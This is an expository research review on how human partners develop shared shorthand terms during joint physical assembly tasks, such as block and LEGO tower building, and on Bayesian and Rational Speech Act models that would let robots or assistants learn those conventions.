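# Designing agents that form and reuse task conventions with people in physical work

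## What task conventions and shared abstractions are

A task convention is a way of saying or doing something that people who work together settle on and then rely on. It usually stands for a series of steps they would otherwise have to spell out. *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cook in training. At first, somebody has to tell the new cook to melt 30 grams of butter in the small pan and then stir in 30 grams of flour. Later, "make a roux" is enough. The shorter instruction saves words and makes the kitchen easier to run. The other cooks can count on the newcomer to finish the whole routine, so they don't have to consider every way the newcomer might do it or assign the melting and stirring to different people.

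For "make a roux" to work, both cooks must treat the melting and the stirring as one unit, which researchers call a procedural abstraction. They also need a signal for that unit, such as a word or a gesture, and each must believe that the other will understand the signal the same way. Cooks can easily meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A cook may have thickened hundreds of sauces this way without hearing the word "roux", or may know the word from a cookbook but not how to make one. Even when two cooks know both the word and the routine, the senior one may still spell out every step because she has no reason to think that the newcomer knows them. A robot or a wearable assistant could fail in any of these ways too, and fixing one failure would do little to fix the others.

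### Lewis's definition of convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people can all gain by fitting their actions together and have several ways to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet, at either restaurant, and 0 if they don't, so each person's best choice depends only on where the other will go.

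A convention, for Lewis, is an arbitrary solution to a problem of this kind that keeps coming back, and it sustains itself because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others keep to it. His full definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurrent situation. The regularity is a convention if and only if these conditions hold, and their holding is common knowledge in the population:

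- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have the same support if at least all but one followed it.

Two people are enough to form a convention. If two people who build block towers together call one of them "the C", each uses the name because the other does, and "the bracket" would have worked just as well if they had started with it. Partners can also have different roles in a convention. When a telephone call drops, one person must call back while the other waits, and they fail to connect if both call or both wait. Similarly, the partner who gives instructions and the partner who builds have different roles in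 the same solution.

Philosophers have disputed almost every condition on Lewis's list, and some of their criticism applies to pairs at work. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. That seems right for "the C" as a label for a C-shaped tower, since a builder may think the tower simply is a C. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge. Many pairs would come up with "the C", so an agent could guess that label before meeting its partner, but it would have to learn a pair's nickname for a shapeless tower from the pair.

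Some psychologists reserve "convention" for what a whole community shares. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, ties conventional words to cultural communities. Doctors can assume that other doctors know "myocardial", and San Franciscans can assume the same of each other with "Noe Valley". "Roux" is a similar word that cooks inherit. Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, cite Lewis and speak of ad hoc conventions when members of a single pair work out their own terms. This report uses the wider sense, which includes ad hoc conventions. An ad hoc convention is a way of saying or doing something that particular partners settle on during their interaction and then rely on.

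### Common ground and the work of grounding

Lewis requires common knowledge, which means that both partners must know what "the C" means, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. People could not check every level. Even if they stopped at the fourth, Clark counts 30 statements to check for two people and more than 11,000 for ten. Lewis's solution is a shared basis, an event or fact that both people have noticed, that shows each of them that both have noticed it, and that points both to the same conclusion. For two builders, the basis might be the previous tower, when one said "the C" and the other built it without trouble. This helps designers because an agent can store an event with a partner, a date and an outcome, but cannot store an infinite regress.

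Clark uses "common ground" to mean everything that a group of people know, believe, perceive or assume and think they share. He distinguishes communal common ground, which comes from belonging to a community such as English speakers or dentists, from personal common ground, which comes from shared experiences and depends on remembering them. Ad hoc conventions are part of personal common ground. Clark doubts that people and chatbots can build much personal common ground, because chatbots have no biographies. But two partners can remember a tower they built together without the things he says chatbots lack, such as mothers, hometowns and hobbies. A record of joint work might partly make up for the missing biography, at least for terms about the work.

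People add to their common ground through what psychologists call grounding, in which conversation partners establish that they have understood each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides grounding into two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a fitting next turn, or unbroken attention. Grounding succeeds when both believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one example, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump says to take the spout, adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and waits for the novice to say "okay" before explaining where it belongs. The partner can also suggest a different wording, as in an example from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) where a listener asks whether the speaker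 means "the small metal thing shaped like an L". When both can see the same objects, they can also establish which one is meant by pointing at it or touching it.

Theories differ on whose effort people try to save when they communicate. Under the older principle, speakers should find the briefest phrase that the listener will fully understand, and get it right first time. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) instead proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, in which partners try to minimise the work they both do from the moment one starts a contribution until both accept it. On this view, it can be sensible to say something half adequate and let the partner help to fix it, because speakers have little time to plan, make mistakes, and often do not know enough about the listener to design a perfect phrase. The method that takes the least effort also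 depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort face to face, but over a keyboard it is hard to time and may interrupt the other person's typing.

Some evidence counts against the collaborative version. Davies (2006) turned the rival principles into hypotheses about dialogue, coded how much effort participants put into their utterances, and tested the hypotheses statistically. The results favoured the principle of least individual effort. Speakers did try to save effort, but each seemed to be saving their own. This can happen even when people want to cooperate. In the example of the dropped telephone call, both people want to talk, but each would rather the other paid for the call. If Davies is right, an agent should not count on its partner to say an extra word for the good of the pair.

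### The repeated reference game

Much of the evidence on how pairs come to share terms comes from the repeated reference game, which Robert Krauss and colleagues devised in the 1960s. One partner, the director, describes a set of items over several rounds, and the other, the matcher, has to pick them out. Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1964 that people shortened their descriptions of a figure as they referred to it repeatedly, but only if their listeners could reply.

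In the best-known version, by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, two students sat on either side of an opaque screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. The director's cards lay in a target order, which the matcher had to reproduce while the two talked freely. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six trials in all. Eight pairs took part. One director's descriptions of a single figure show the usual pattern. On the first trial, the director described it as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. By the fourth trial, the director had settled on "the ice skater".

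Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher accepts it, rose from 18% of placements at first to 84% at the end. Pairs were accurate as well as fast, with an error rate of only 2% over the whole experiment.

Some of this could be explained without any agreement between the partners. As the matcher places more cards, fewer remain, and a shorter description is enough to pick out the next one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs checked for this. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position in the sequence. On the sixth trial, they shrank by only 0.4 words per position, although the same 12 cards ran out in the same way. If the shrinking number of cards were the whole cause, the two declines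 should have been equally steep. By the sixth trial, the pairs had wordings they had both accepted, and the number of cards left hardly mattered. The sample was small, with eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates, but the effects were large.

The agreed wordings also last. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark reported that people in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Partners within one conversation came to use the same term, which is called lexical entrainment. Brennan and Clark explained it by conceptual pacts, temporary agreements between partners about how to think of an object. Partners who had needed a specific name to tell one dog from another often kept using it when "dog" would have been enough. They could also drop a pact that stopped working, as when they switched from "shoe" to "penny loafer" once a second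 kind of shoe appeared. Psychologists still argue about how far a pact holds only with the partner who made it, and this matters for an agent that serves several people.

### What assembly adds

In the tangram game, the experimenters give both partners each figure on its own card, so the pair only has to find a name for it. In assembly, the partners must also work out which units to name. Someone looking at eight blocks may see eight blocks, two towers, a single scene, or a corner that several towers share. McCarthy and colleagues point out that earlier models of convention explained how partners find ways to refer to concepts they already have, but not where new concepts come from. On their account, a speaker needs the chunk in her own mind before she can name it. She must then weigh her uncertainty about whether her partner has it too against her wish to be brief.

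The partners may also learn a chunk at different times. McCarthy and colleagues' model assumes that both learn at the same rate, but they concede that people outside the laboratory probably don't, because they start with different knowledge and see the task from different perspectives. They also suggest that language may help people discover chunks, so hearing "the C" might lead a builder to see four blocks as one thing. In that case, a builder can hear the name before learning the chunk, and an agent would have to learn both together from a few examples.

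The listener also has more to do than a matcher, who only picks a card. A builder has to turn "the C, on the left" back into steps and carry them out in an order that keeps the tower standing, and may know exactly which tower the partner means and still build it wrongly. But the speaker can see from each block on the table how the builder understood the words. That may be why instructions grew shorter in McCarthy and colleagues' block-tower experiment even though the builders could not send messages back. Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers had not shortened theirs under that condition. Builders can also come to act in chunks. In Maeda and colleagues' laboratory study, many went from placing single blocks to assembling the whole tower before setting it down.

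Mistakes matter more when the listener acts. Choosing the wrong card wastes a few seconds, while burning flour or cutting a plank too short wastes material. The criterion for grounding depends on the purpose, so partners in such work would probably want stronger evidence before they trust a short term. Toy blocks are a poor test of this because mistakes with them do little harm.

Researchers have proposed four ways to build an agent that can form and reuse conventions with people. Designers could have the agent infer what its partner means by each term, train it to use messages that are short but still succeed, separate its knowledge of the task from what it learns about a particular partner, or let people teach it their terms directly. Proponents of these approaches disagree about why people and current AI models fail to settle on shared terms, and whether findings from tasks with screens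 and toy blocks hold for machines that act in the physical world.

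## How people shorten instructions when they build together

In two experiments, pairs who repeatedly built the same towers stopped describing blocks and started naming towers. In one, strangers worked online and the Instructor could only type. In the other, a laboratory study, partners sat in separate rooms with real LEGO, and the Instructor could talk and gesture. McCarthy and colleagues first reported the online experiment, and Maeda and colleagues reanalysed it five years later alongside the new laboratory study. The online results in both papers come from the same 98 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

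### Typing instructions for block towers

The researchers recruited 146 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and put them into 73 pairs. In each pair, one person was the Instructor throughout and the other was the Builder. In each trial, the Instructor saw a picture of two towers side by side, and the Builder saw an empty grid. Each tower had four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two lying flat. The Instructor typed a message of up to 100 characters, the Builder placed some blocks, and they took turns until all eight blocks were on the grid. The Builder could not move a block after placing it. The Instructor could watch the blocks appear, but the Builder could not write back. After the eighth block, both partners saw how the result differed from the target.

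Each scene combined two of the same three towers. The three possible pairs each appeared once in each of four rounds, for 12 trials in all. Each tower therefore appeared in eight trials, four times on the left and four on the right. Each pair appeared in only four trials, so a name for a tower would be useful twice as often as a name for a whole scene.

The researchers excluded 24 of the 73 pairs. They kept a pair only if it reached at least 75% accuracy on at least three-quarters of the trials and neither partner reported being confused or not fluent in English. They had registered these rules in advance, so they could not pick the pairs that suited their hypothesis. But the rules removed people who kept misunderstanding each other, leaving 49 pairs for whom the task went fairly well. This means the results can't be used to estimate how often two strangers fail to form conventions at all.

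Maeda and colleagues scored each scene with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the target that the Builder's blocks covered, and precision is the share of what the Builder placed that belonged there. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a perfect copy scores 1 and a scene with no overlap scores 0. The average rose from 0.88 in the first round, which is roughly one block out of place, to 0.98 in the last. Instructors also wrote less. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that they used about 11 fewer words per trial with each new round, and that by the last round they were sending about two fewer messages per trial. The later analysis, which allowed for more differences between pairs and between scenes, confirmed both declines.

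### From blocks to towers

Instructors shortened their messages by changing the words they used to refer to things, not only by leaving out small words. McCarthy and colleagues asked two annotators to extract the referring expressions from every message, without telling them where each message came from. They then compared how often each pair used each word in the first and last rounds. Instructors used "block" and "horizontal" less, and "shape" and "C" more. In the first round, an Instructor might ask for "two blocks placed horizontally side by side". By the fourth, one could write "upside down U one spot from left".

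Four annotators who did not know the hypotheses counted the references to blocks and towers in each message. Their counts agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. References to blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while references to towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1.

These averages suggest that Instructors at first named towers in addition to describing their blocks, and later used the names instead. Each scene had eight blocks. In the first round, Instructors described nearly all of them one by one and also mentioned some towers, so they must often have named towers whose blocks they also described individually. In one first-round message, for example, the Instructor places a last block "to form a long looking C". In the final round, Instructors mentioned an average of 1.1 towers, which account for 4.4 blocks at four blocks each, and made 3.6 references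 to single blocks, bringing the total to eight. This sum is rough because an Instructor could mention the same block twice.

The change was also incomplete. Every scene had two towers, so an average of 1.1 references per trial leaves almost one tower unnamed. This could mean that most Instructors named one tower and described the other block by block, or that about half named both towers and the rest named neither. In the first case, an agent would have to follow instructions that mix names and blocks, and in the second it would have to notice that some partners never use names.

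Pairs did not develop names for whole scenes, which is consistent with scenes recurring half as often as towers. Pairs also rarely named parts of towers, which is harder to explain. The L and the C, for example, had the same two blocks at the lower left, so a name for that corner would have been useful in many trials. McCarthy and colleagues could not tell whether Instructors failed to see such parts as units or chose not to name them.

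Different pairs also settled on different words. Maeda and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two pairs use every word in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. The average divergence between pairs rose by 0.080 from the first round to the last, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.118. It rose even though "C" and "L" became more common overall, because nearly everyone starts with the same ordinary words for blocks and then replaces them with various names. When McCarthy and colleagues plotted the pairs by vocabulary, the last round showed several clusters, each with its own typical words.

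Some of the rise in divergence may come from the shorter messages, because two small samples of words will differ more by chance than two large ones. Neither paper describes a correction for this. The divergence also compares one pair with another, and neither paper reports how often a pair kept the same name for a tower from one round to the next. The rising accuracy and falling word counts suggest that pairs did keep their names, but a direct count would be better evidence that they had formed conventions.

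McCarthy and colleagues also noticed, but did not measure, that Instructors often seemed to mention an earlier trial around the time they first used an expression for a whole tower. If this is common, Instructors were using the earlier tower as the kind of shared basis that Lewis described, and the Builder would understand the new word from a reminder of that tower, without the Instructor listing the blocks again.

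Neither experiment had a comparison group that built new towers in every round. Some of the improvement must therefore come from practice, as Builders got used to placing blocks and Instructors learned how much detail a Builder needed. Practice could explain the better accuracy and even the shorter messages, but not why Instructors switched from talking about horizontal blocks to talking about Cs.

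### Speech and hands with real blocks

A person who can only type cannot point at a spot or show how to turn a tower. The laboratory study let Instructors use their hands. *Using Gesture and Language to Establish Multimodal Conventions in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Maeda, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) announced the study in a one-page abstract, and the full results came out in 2026.

Maeda and colleagues wanted to know how much each channel of communication conveyed, so they limited the Instructor to speech and hand movements and the Builder's reply to a photograph. Seating both partners at one table would have been simpler, but a Builder's questions and pauses constantly change what the Instructor says face to face. Clark and Krych, in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, videotaped pairs assembling ten LEGO models and found that the pairs were much slower when the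 director could not see the builder's workspace. An instruction in free conversation could therefore be short because the partners share a name for the tower, or because the Builder is already reaching for the right block. Gaze and facial expressions also convey information that is hard to record.

Twenty pairs took part, and the participants' average age was about 24. All the Instructors were native English speakers, while 11 of the 20 Builders were fluent but not native. The partners sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets, which show virtual objects within the wearer's view of the real room. The Instructor looked at a virtual tower and recorded a message of up to two minutes. The Builder then heard the Instructor's voice and saw a pair of virtual hands moving over the real building area. The hands appeared from the Instructor's viewpoint, because people in pilot tests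 who saw them from outside could not always tell whose left was meant. The Builder could pause or rewind the message, and then built with physical blocks on a two-by-two grid. When the Builder finished a step, a camera sent a photograph to the Instructor, who could record a correction or further steps, or end the trial.

The three towers each had three LEGO blocks. Two were flat and looked like the letters C and L. The third, which the researchers called TREE, extended in all three dimensions, had no obvious name, and was hard to represent with two hands. The pairs built only one tower per trial, because the online pairs had not come to treat two towers as a unit. Each tower appeared once in each of four rounds, again making 12 trials, and each time it had a new combination of position and orientation. A pair could reuse a name for the shape, but the Instructor still had to explain where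 the tower went and which way it faced.

### Shorter messages and faster building

In Maeda and colleagues' study, the success rate per message rose from 74.03% in the first round to 98.36% in the last. Counting by message makes the first round look worse than it probably was. The pairs built 60 towers in each round, and the percentages match 57 successes out of 77 messages in the first round and 60 out of 61 in the last. If those were the counts, some first-round messages counted as failures only because the tower needed another message, and the pairs may have eventually built all but three of that round's towers correctly.

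The messages became about 13 seconds shorter with each round. The time from receiving a message to finishing the work fell by about 20 seconds per round, but this included the time the Builder spent playing the message. Shorter messages could therefore account for about two-thirds of the drop.

Instructors used about 25 fewer words per trial with each round. They used significantly fewer words for the L and significantly more for TREE, but this gap narrowed over the rounds. Over the whole experiment, they said "C" 82 times and "L" 29 times. For TREE, they said "T" 36 times, "cross" 21 times and "tree" only four times. A few people called the C an "alligator" or a "crocodile". A rotated L was sometimes called a "J".

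If its designers had given an agent the researchers' own word for the third tower, the agent would have started with the least popular of the three main names. The "J" poses a different problem because the Instructor is naming the same tower by how it looks when turned. An agent would have to work out that the L and the J are built the same way.

The paper reports that 86.7% of Instructors used at least one tower word in the first round. This is probably the share of first-round towers for which the Instructor used such a word, since it matches 52 out of 60. It cannot be a share of the 20 Instructors, because 17 would be 85% and 18 would be 90%. Either way, Instructors tried names in the first round, without needing several rounds of practice.

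Instructors relied more on the names over time. The share of message time they spent on tower-level instructions rose from 11.93% in the first round to 27.29% in the last, and the change in how they divided their time was statistically significant (p = .015). More than 70% of the time still went on blocks or other talk. But the share of time understates how much Instructors used the names, because a name like "the C" is meant to be quicker to say than a description of three blocks.

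In the first round, Instructors usually described the blocks and then gave the tower's name near the end of the message. In later rounds they gave the name early, and most of this change happened between the first rounds. The first-round order makes sense for teaching a word, because the Builder hears what a "C" consists of before hearing its name. After that, the Instructor can give the name first so that the Builder knows what the rest of the message is about.

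Early on, Instructors might also give the name last because they don't notice that the tower looks like a C until they have described its parts. The benefit to the Builder would then be accidental. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the Instructor was new to the towers too. A good test would be to have an Instructor practise alone beforehand. If that person still described the blocks first, it would probably be for the Builder's sake.

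Builders also changed how they worked. In the first round, 19 of the 20 placed the blocks on the grid one at a time, but in the last round, 11 put the whole tower together before setting it down. The time to the last placed block fell by about 16 seconds per round, while the time to the first fell by only three, although the messages were shrinking by 13. The change in building method probably explains the smaller drop, because a Builder who assembles the tower in the hand puts nothing on the grid until it is nearly finished.

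The names may not have caused this change. A person who builds a C four times might start assembling it in the hand without hearing a name for it. Nine Builders did not assemble shapes in the hand even in the last round, when nearly every message succeeded, so a partner can understand a name and still place blocks one at a time.

### How speech and gesture divide the work

Instructors used their hands to move imaginary blocks, point to where a block should go, or show the shape of a whole tower. Two of the researchers watched the recordings from the first and last rounds and coded each gesture. In 41 of the 78 gestures for whole towers, the Instructor held the hands still in the shape of the tower, and in the other 37 the Instructor traced it in the air. The two coders talked through their disagreements and sometimes asked a third colleague, so there is no measure of how well they would have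 agreed independently. They also knew what the study was about, unlike the annotators of the online messages. For both reasons, the gesture results deserve somewhat less confidence.

The share of time that Instructors spent on block gestures and tower gestures did not change significantly between the first and last rounds. By contrast, *Reduction in gesture during the production of repeated references* describes repeated references as containing fewer words and fewer gestures than initial ones. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction*, a review of research on how people use their bodies in conversation, reports that people typically gesture less often, and convey less with their gestures, when they share knowledge with the listener, although there are exceptions. These findings need not conflict with the LEGO study, because if the messages get much shorter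 and gestures take up the same share of them, the Instructor still gestures for less time in total.

Instructors usually gestured a tower's shape after saying its name. Maeda and colleagues think that Instructors used these gestures in the first round to establish what the name meant, and later relied more on the word alone. In some later trials, an Instructor did say "C" early and made no gesture for it. But the researchers also report that the way Instructors spread information about tower shape across speech and gesture did not change over the rounds. Their interpretation is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support.

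The evidence is better for position and orientation. Coders classified each piece of information as redundant, complementary or language-only. It was redundant if the Instructor gave it in both speech and gesture, such as by saying "on the left half" and pointing there. It was complementary if the words were unclear without the gesture, as with "here" or "like this", and language-only if there was no gesture. The table shows how much of the information was redundant in the first round and the change that Maeda and colleagues report. The p-values are for a test of whether the overall split between the three types changed.

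| Information | Redundant in first round | Reported change by last round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of blocks | 81% | down 17% | .085 |
| Orientation of blocks | 84% | down 13% | .20 |
| Position of towers | 26% | up 45% | .0009 |
| Orientation of towers | 27% | up 31% | .16 |

Only the shift for tower position was statistically significant. The other three shifts went in the direction the researchers describe, but with 20 pairs they could be due to chance. The fall in redundancy for blocks is also hard to interpret because Instructors gave fewer block instructions in the last round, and those who still gave them may not be typical of the whole group.

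The paper does not specify whether the changes are in percentage points or relative. The difference is small for blocks, where redundancy for position would fall from 81% to either 64% or 67%. For tower position, redundancy would rise to 71% if the change is in percentage points, but only to about 38% if it is relative. Percentage points seem more likely, because a rise as small as the relative one would be unlikely to give so low a p-value with so few pairs.

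Maeda and colleagues attribute the rise to emphasis. The shape of the C never changed, so the Instructor could convey it in a word. Its position and orientation were new each time, so the Instructor both described and showed them to keep the Builder from repeating the old placement. On this account, people put less effort into conveying what their partner already knows and use some of the effort saved to emphasize what has changed.

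But the rise could simply come from habit. In the first round, more than half of the tower-level instructions contained no information about position, and more than a third contained none about orientation, because the Instructor had already said where each block went, usually in both speech and gesture. Once Instructors said "the C" instead of describing each block, they had to give the position of the whole tower. They may have kept their habit of pointing while they talked and applied it to towers instead of blocks. To separate this from emphasis, researchers would need some trials in which a tower returned to the same place. If Instructors were emphasising changes, they should point less in those trials. This experiment had no such trials, because position and orientation always varied.

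### Instructors who drifted apart

Some Instructors changed in opposite directions, which the averages do not show. When describing the position of blocks, eight of the 20 Instructors drifted towards vague words with a gesture, such as saying "here" and pointing. Maeda and colleagues call them the Prefer H group, for hands. Another four, the Prefer U group, drifted towards utterances alone and eventually stopped gesturing. The remaining eight fitted neither group. The overall shift for block position was not significant, perhaps partly because the opposite changes offset each other.

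Both groups were saving effort, one by pointing so that they could use fewer words, and the other by using good phrases for parts of the grid so that they could gesture less. The researchers suggest that some Instructors may have stopped gesturing because their arms were tired or they had grown familiar with the grid. Their computational model represents the two groups by varying how much effort speech and gesture take. However, the researchers identified the groups from the results, and each Instructor contributed only three towers in the first round and three in the last, so another set of 20 pairs might divide differently.

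Instructions about orientation changed somewhat differently. Eight Instructors again shifted towards vague words with gestures, but a quarter of the pairs became more redundant, more often giving a block's orientation in both words and gestures. Maeda and colleagues suggest that this is because turning a hand in place is easier than reaching out to a spot on the grid, though they have not tested this. Only five Instructors were in the Prefer H group for both position and orientation. One Instructor stopped using gestures to show where a block should go but came to rely on them to show which way it should face. An agent that stopped tracking this person's hands because they gave positions in words would miss the orientation information.

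## The view that agents should infer their partner's meanings

The researchers who ran the tower experiments also built simulated Instructors and Builders that form conventions with each other. McCarthy and colleagues made the first version, for typed instructions, and Maeda and colleagues extended it to speech and gesture. Neither team had a person take either role. Applied to a robot or a wearable assistant, their approach would have the agent build a library of chunks that have proved useful and infer, from what its partner says and does, which chunk each of the partner's words stands for.

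The best argument for inferring meanings is that partners have very little evidence to learn from. In the laboratory study, each pair saw a given tower only four times. A method that needed thousands of examples of a name would not learn it before the work ended, but an agent that starts with a short list of possible meanings may need only one or two. The agent can also estimate how uncertain it is. If it gives "bracket" a 60% chance of meaning the C-shaped tower, it can ask before it builds, or describe the blocks instead of using the name when it is giving instructions. Designers can also read the agent's beliefs and correct them.

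### Which chunks to keep

The method for building the library comes from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a system that learns to write computer programs. It works in cycles. It first searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, then finds pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library. Finally, it trains a neural network on those solutions and on new problems made up from the library, which speeds up the next search. Pieces added later can contain earlier ones. After learning from tasks about lists of numbers, the system could sort a list with five calls to its library. The same program takes 32 calls when written with only the starting commands, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than 10^72 years.

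They also gave the system 107 towers of toy blocks to copy, half for training and half for testing. It received a picture of each tower and the location of every block, and had to write a program for a simulated hand. It added adjustable routines for arches, staircases and bridges to its library. It learned to solve nearly all the test towers, while none of the alternatives got past 60%. Across the different task types, the full system also did better than versions that stored each finished solution whole. An agent that remembered every tower it had built with a partner, but not their common parts, would probably have the same weakness.

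McCarthy and colleagues used a much smaller version. Their agents start with commands for placing a horizontal or vertical block and for moving the hand left or right. After each trial, the model considers pieces of program that it could add and scores each possible library:

score = −(total length of all towers so far, each written as briefly as possible) − w × (number of items in the library)

This is the logarithm of a Bayesian posterior probability, leaving out a constant. The first term is higher for libraries that make the towers quick to describe, and the second subtracts w for each item. If w is 0, adding items carries no penalty and the best library contains every scene, while a large enough w stops the library from ever growing.

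Suppose a chunk replaces four symbols with one, saving three symbols each time its tower appears. The chunk is worth adding once three times the number of appearances is greater than the penalty w. McCarthy and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3.2 and 9.6, at which this chunk would be worth adding after one, two and four appearances. Each tower appeared twice per round in the online experiment, so the agents would add the chunk during the first round at the two lower penalties and during the second at the highest. In the actual simulations, the agents learned whole towers over a wide range of penalties, but considerably later at the highest one.

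The agents also always learned parts of towers before whole towers, which people rarely did, and they learned more of these parts when the penalty was low. They often added the lower-left corner that the L and the C share. Every scene contained the L, the C or both, so this corner appeared 16 times in 12 trials, compared with eight times for any single tower. A learner that looks for savings would probably find it early.

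If people saw the corner as a unit but chose not to name it, the library is right and the model of how Instructors choose their words needs to change. But if they never saw it as a unit, an agent with this library would confuse its partner by offering names for corners. The order and timing of the Builders' moves might help show which explanation is correct, since a person who sees two blocks as a unit will probably place one right after the other.

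The simulated Instructor can't name a tower the first time it appears, whatever the penalty, because the library grows only after a trial. People in the laboratory often named towers on first sight, presumably because they already knew the letters C and L. Designers could put letters and other familiar shapes in the library from the start. As a related step, McCarthy and colleagues planned to collect the expressions that people already tend to use for these towers.

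A harder problem is that the model gives both agents the same library after every trial, which assumes that partners learn at the same rate. The Instructor may be unsure which chunk a word means to the Builder, but always knows that the Builder has the chunk. McCarthy and colleagues were working on a library learner that also uses language, which might let a listener pick up a chunk from its name. A designer could also run the learner twice, once on the agent's own experience and once on what the partner has seen, and let the agent freely use only the names of chunks that turn up both times. This would still miss anything the partner had learned elsewhere.

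### Choosing between a name and a description

An agent that has a chunk must decide whether to name it or describe it in full. Both tower models use the Rational Speech Act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this framework, speakers imagine how a listener would interpret each possible message and tend to choose one that will be understood and takes little effort to say. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on how listeners work out what a description refers to, calls the framework the dominant computational approach to reference.

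Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, set out the mathematics for reference games. They begin with an imagined "literal listener", who knows only which words are true of which objects and picks at random among the objects that fit. If two of three towers are tall, "the tall one" gives this listener a 50% chance of picking the right one. The speaker scores each message by the listener's chance of success and the effort of producing it:

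utility = (1 − c) × ln(chance that the literal listener picks the target) − c × (cost of the message)

The weight c lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much the speaker cares about effort, which is usually measured by the number of words. The speaker chooses each message with probability proportional to exp(α × utility). The speaker nearly always picks the message with the highest utility when α is large, but often picks others when α is small.

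In assembly, the Instructor also has to choose how to divide the tower into steps. McCarthy and colleagues therefore let the Instructor compare whole programs, some made of single blocks and some using chunks:

U = (1 − b) × (sum of ln P over the steps) − b × (number of steps)

P is the chance that the Builder understands a step as the Instructor intended, and b is the weight on length. Suppose b = 0.2 and a tower needs six basic instructions, which the Builder is certain to understand. The Instructor could instead give a name and a position, but the name is new and could refer to any of five chunks the Builder knows.

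| Message | Steps | Chance that the Builder understands | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six basic instructions | 6 | 1 | −1.20 |
| New name and a position | 2 | 1/5 | −1.69 |
| Same name and a position, later on | 2 | 0.9 | −0.48 |

At first, the long message scores better because the name is too risky. Once the Builder has a 90% chance of understanding the name, the short message scores much higher, so the Instructor switches to it. The two messages score equally when that chance is about 37%.

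That threshold depends heavily on b. At b = 0.3, it falls to 18%, so the Instructor would try the new name straight away. At b = 0.5, it is only 2%, and at b = 0 the Instructor would never prefer the name. In the simulations, Instructors with b above 0.5 always used the shortest program they had, and by the third round they had replaced nearly all their block instructions, even though their Builders made more mistakes. Instructors with b = 0 kept describing blocks even when they had chunks available. The simulations matched the human data best at b = 0.3. The researchers picked this value by comparing the simulated Instructors with the real ones, so the match shows that the model can behave like people but doesn't test a prediction.

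The cautious Instructor in the example also has trouble getting started, because it needs evidence that the Builder understands the name and can get that evidence only by using the name. With α = 8, the value in Hawkins and colleagues' main simulations, it would try the new name only about 2% of the time. Human Instructors avoided this problem by describing the blocks and then adding the name. The simulated Instructor can't do this, because it conveys each tower only once, either as blocks or by name.

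Hawkins and colleagues let their speakers combine words, which gives a safer way to begin. In one simulation, a speaker wants to pick out one of two objects and thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener. Using one word has a 45% chance of misleading the listener. If the speaker uses both, there is about a 30% chance that both point to the target, a 20% chance that both point to the other object, and a 50% chance that they contradict each other and the listener has to guess. Because the score is logarithmic, a false belief lowers it much more than a guess does, so the longer message scores better despite the extra word. As the partners succeed together, the speaker becomes surer of each word and drops one. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, messages shrank from about 1.5 words to about one.

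### Learning from what the partner does

The partners become surer by updating their beliefs about each other's lexicon. Suppose there are two towers and two new words, "zig" and "zag". If each word can mean either tower, there are four possible lexicons, and an agent with no other information gives each a probability of 1/4. After each trial, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(lexicon, given what happened) ∝ P(what happened, given the lexicon) × P(lexicon)

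If the Instructor says "zig" and the Builder correctly builds the first tower, both raise the probability of lexicons in which "zig" means that tower. They also come to think it more likely that "zag" means the second tower, because an Instructor whose lexicon used both words for the first tower might have said "zag" instead. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, pairs that began with no shared meanings reached stable ones this way, and chance events in the early trials largely decided which ones.

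Partners can both learn from a misunderstanding and still disagree about what a word means. Suppose the Instructor says "zig" for the first tower and the Builder builds the second. The Builder then sees the target and learns that the Instructor uses "zig" for the first tower, while the Instructor sees what the Builder did and learns that the Builder takes "zig" to mean the second. Each has moved towards the other's meaning, so they may misunderstand each other again. Hawkins and colleagues reduce this problem by giving older trials less weight, which helps an agent recover from early misunderstandings sooner. In their simulations, a trial counts for 80% as much as the one after it, so one from five trials earlier counts for about a third as much as the latest.

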